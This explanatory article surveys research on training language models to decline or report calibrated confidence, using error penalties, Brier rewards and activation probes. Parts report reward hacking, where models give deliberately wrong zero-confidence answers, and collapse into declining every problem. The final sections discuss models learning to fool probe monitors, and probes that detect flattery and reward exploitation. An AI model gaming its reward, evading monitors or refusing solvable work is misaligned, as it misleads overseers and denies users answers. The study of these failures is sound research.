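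Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models declined roughly 5% to 15% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. Every run used the same starting model, puzzles and algorithm, though the settings differed slightly in the run without a penalty. These results come close to meeting the fifth condition, that changing only the reward makes the model act on the signal.

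The models could have done this by recognising hard puzzles. But Mohamadi and colleagues also took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and repeated the question each time it declined. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had declined, and its decision may have depended on how the reasoning had gone in that attempt. Some randomness in when it declined would produce a similar rise.

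They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder MATH problems. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% of problems to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined 34.4% of the problems and its right answers fell to about 63%. It lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided, which still improves the total score when an error loses ten times as many points as a right answer gains. Declining the same share of problems at random would have left about 7.5% wrong, so the model was more likely to decline problems it would have gotten wrong.

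Stating the penalty in the prompt did much less, as in Kalai and colleagues' test. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven of 2025's frontier models how many points they would lose for each error. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models almost never declined a GSM8K problem, although declining every problem would have scored higher. Here too, the models may not have acted on their uncertainty, or may have had none.

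### When declining takes over

The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle under the penalty of 20, so training had missed a much better policy.

Arora and colleagues explain how this can happen. They assign a reward of 1 for success, *c* for declining and 0 for an error, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is above *c*. (A value of 0.8 is equivalent to an error penalty of 4.) Early in training, a model may solve so few problems that it gets more reward by declining almost all of them. It then makes too few attempts to learn from. With *c* = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, ended up declining every training problem.

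The expected reward is *p*<sub>S</sub> + *c p*<sub>F</sub>, where *p*<sub>S</sub>, *p*<sub>F</sub> and *p*<sub>E</sub> are the probabilities of success, declining and error. Suppose that the model declines 98% of the time and divides the rest equally between success and error. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per outcome, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the score for success is

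$$p_S\,(1 - p_S - c\,p_F) = 0.01 \times 0.598 \approx 0.006$$

so training hardly moves the model. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as successes become rare. The slope at the same point is about 0.59, roughly a hundred times as steep.

The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. If an attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time and *c* = 0.8, never trying maximises the expected reward, but the logarithmic objective is highest when the model tries (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22%, of the time. This keeps the model attempting such problems, though most of those attempts will fail. If the model declines in every sample, this method has nothing to reinforce either.

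They trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with five values of *c*, each paired with an instruction, from always guessing to being careful. On AIME problems, errors fell from 79.1% with the always-guess instruction to 8.9% with the most careful one, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The published figures imply that the model declined at least 73% of the problems and that at most two-thirds of its remaining answers were right. That is far better than the one in five it got right when always guessing, but below the 80% that the payoff requires.

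Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, but the model responded only weakly to the penalty. Arora and colleagues had more success, possibly because they used a different objective, though their models and tasks also differed.

On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions from many fields, their model's average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. An instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. The gain is hard to interpret, because declining more often can raise F1 without better judgement. If half the questions in a test call for abstention, a model that declines every question gets an F1 of 0.667.

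### Paying for honest confidence

Declining is an all-or-nothing decision. A model could instead answer and state its confidence, and leave the user to decide what to do with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward this with the Brier score, a measure that forecasters use. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

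$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when *q* = *p*. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0.45 if it states 50%. Since honest confidence earns *p*² on average, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

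The reward needs the correctness term. Under the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence receives no penalty, while an answer given with 70% confidence that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, has the same weakness even when a correctness reward is added. A model that honestly reports 20% confidence in an answer with a 20% chance of being correct then receives −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0. In a small prediction game, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The same reward did not have this effect on ordinary questions.

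Under the Brier reward, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average, so the model should still guess. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, a model trained only for correctness and a model trained with the Brier reward both gave a wrong name, so a user who ignores the confidence is no better off with the second model. The first model gave its answer with 100% confidence, while the second noted that the person was not well known in the field and put its confidence at 25%.

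The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to notice that evidence was missing. On the original HotpotQA questions, training with the Brier reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the ordinary reward.

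The model trained only for correctness had not stated its confidence during training, and it stated nearly 100% for almost every answer. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the error only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the training.

### Was the signal there before?

Damani and colleagues also tried to estimate confidence for the model trained only for correctness, using a linear probe on its last layer and a second 7-billion-parameter model given its written solutions. The table gives AUROC. All the training used HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, shown in the first column. TriviaQA and SimpleQA supply no text, so the model has to recall the facts.

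| Source of the confidence | Missing paragraphs | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on that model | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Second model reading its solutions | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Probability of its answer tokens | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

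This evidence suggests that the Brier reward taught the model something. If the reward had only brought out a signal the model already had, the probe would probably have scored higher than 0.55 or 0.57. But the probe read only the last layer. Orgad and colleagues' best probe on TriviaQA, in another model of this size, scored higher than the 0.73 here, so the hidden states may contain more than this probe found.

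The probed model is also not the right baseline, because training with each reward started from the same pretrained model. Damani and colleagues probed neither that pretrained model nor the model trained with the Brier reward. Refitting the probe on each of the three models would show whether the signal grew with the reward or was already present in the pretrained model.

On questions with missing paragraphs, a second model's judgments from reading the solutions were almost as informative as the trained model's own confidence. The evidence was in the text, so using it required no special access to the trained model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, the trained model's confidence was much more informative than any of the alternatives. The model had not learned more trivia, since its accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 62.2% under the ordinary reward. Training seems to have linked its stated confidence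 to some trace of how well it recalled a fact, and this link carried over from a task where the facts were mostly in the text provided.

A separate model trained with the Brier reward on mathematics alone also improved on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.67, but its AUROC was only 0.52 on the more obscure facts in SimpleQA. Even the model trained on HotpotQA remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where it answered 12.1% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.34.

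None of the abstention experiments here reports whether a probe could have predicted the model's errors before training. Song and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues report how often their models declined to answer. *Honesty Is a Race* did use frozen and refit probes, but it studied a reward that made honest models bluff.

### Facts the model can't recall

A direct test on factual questions gave weaker results than the tests on mathematics. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. A right answer scored 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. A further reward of up to 1 depended on the share of claims in the reasoning that matched a reference text. Ignoring this further reward, answering has a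 higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

On 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced the distilled model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and doubled its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave five right answers both before and after training. It declined 61 more questions without lowering that count, whereas declining 61 of its earlier answers at random would have lost one or two right answers. That difference is too small to support Ren and colleagues' claim that the model learned the boundary of its knowledge.

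The models answered more questions correctly on a Chinese set of the same kind. The Skywork model declined 49 more questions, and its right answers fell from 27 to 22. Declining that many at random would have removed about six right answers. The distilled model's right answers rose from 18 to 20 while it declined 28 more questions. Overall, these figures look more like a general increase in caution than the selective abstention that Mohamadi and colleagues found on MATH.

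Even with that caution, both models still answered about 60% of the SimpleQA questions, far more than the reward favoured. A model that is right on only 2% or 3% of the questions it answers should decline nearly all of them. The models may not have trained for long enough, or their training questions may have been easier. Whatever the reason, the reward did not quickly uncover a reliable sense of which facts they knew.

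### A probe as the reward

The rewards described so far depend on a reference answer. Long responses contain dozens of claims, and checking each one takes a lot of work. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead based the reward on probes of the model's own activations. They trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had searched the web to check claims made by Google's Gemma 3 12B.

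One pair of probes found factual claims in Gemma's responses and flagged the likely errors. Gemma then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward was their scores multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. This rewarded the model for handling flagged claims well, not for avoiding false claims in the first place.

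With the probes running alongside it, and with the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help.
- 35 points came from putting retractions and corrections into the response as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the response more accurate.
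- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

The untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 30% with the same monitor and its own corrections placed in the text, so much of the benefit came from the outside monitor flagging where the model should look. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per response as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so its 10-point improvement without help did not come from giving vaguer answers.

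The corrections bear most directly on the argument from ignored knowledge. Of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, the trained model replaced 22% with a correct statement and properly retracted another 36%. So in at least some cases, the model could produce a right answer after first writing a wrong one. The probes were also better at picking good corrections than Gemma was when asked to grade them, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. That gap resembles the one Orgad and colleagues found, but the probes had been trained on Gemini's checked labels, while Gemma graded the corrections without that training.

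Training a model against a probe could teach the model to fool it. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the new text. After training, they used the reward probes to choose among corrections, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were nearly the same, so the probes still ranked corrections well using the trained model's activations.

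When run on the trained model, the probes that flagged errors caught only 56% of the hallucinations, though 85% of their flags were right. They had an AUROC of 0.94 in an earlier test on the original model, where Gemini had marked out the claims for them. The two tests differed in more than whether the model had been trained, so the missed errors don't show that the signal had weakened.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied the same risk for other behaviours, including flattery, harmful answers and exploiting flaws in a reward. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward. It could fail when training also adjusted the hidden states directly to change that score, although refitting the probe usually recovered the information.
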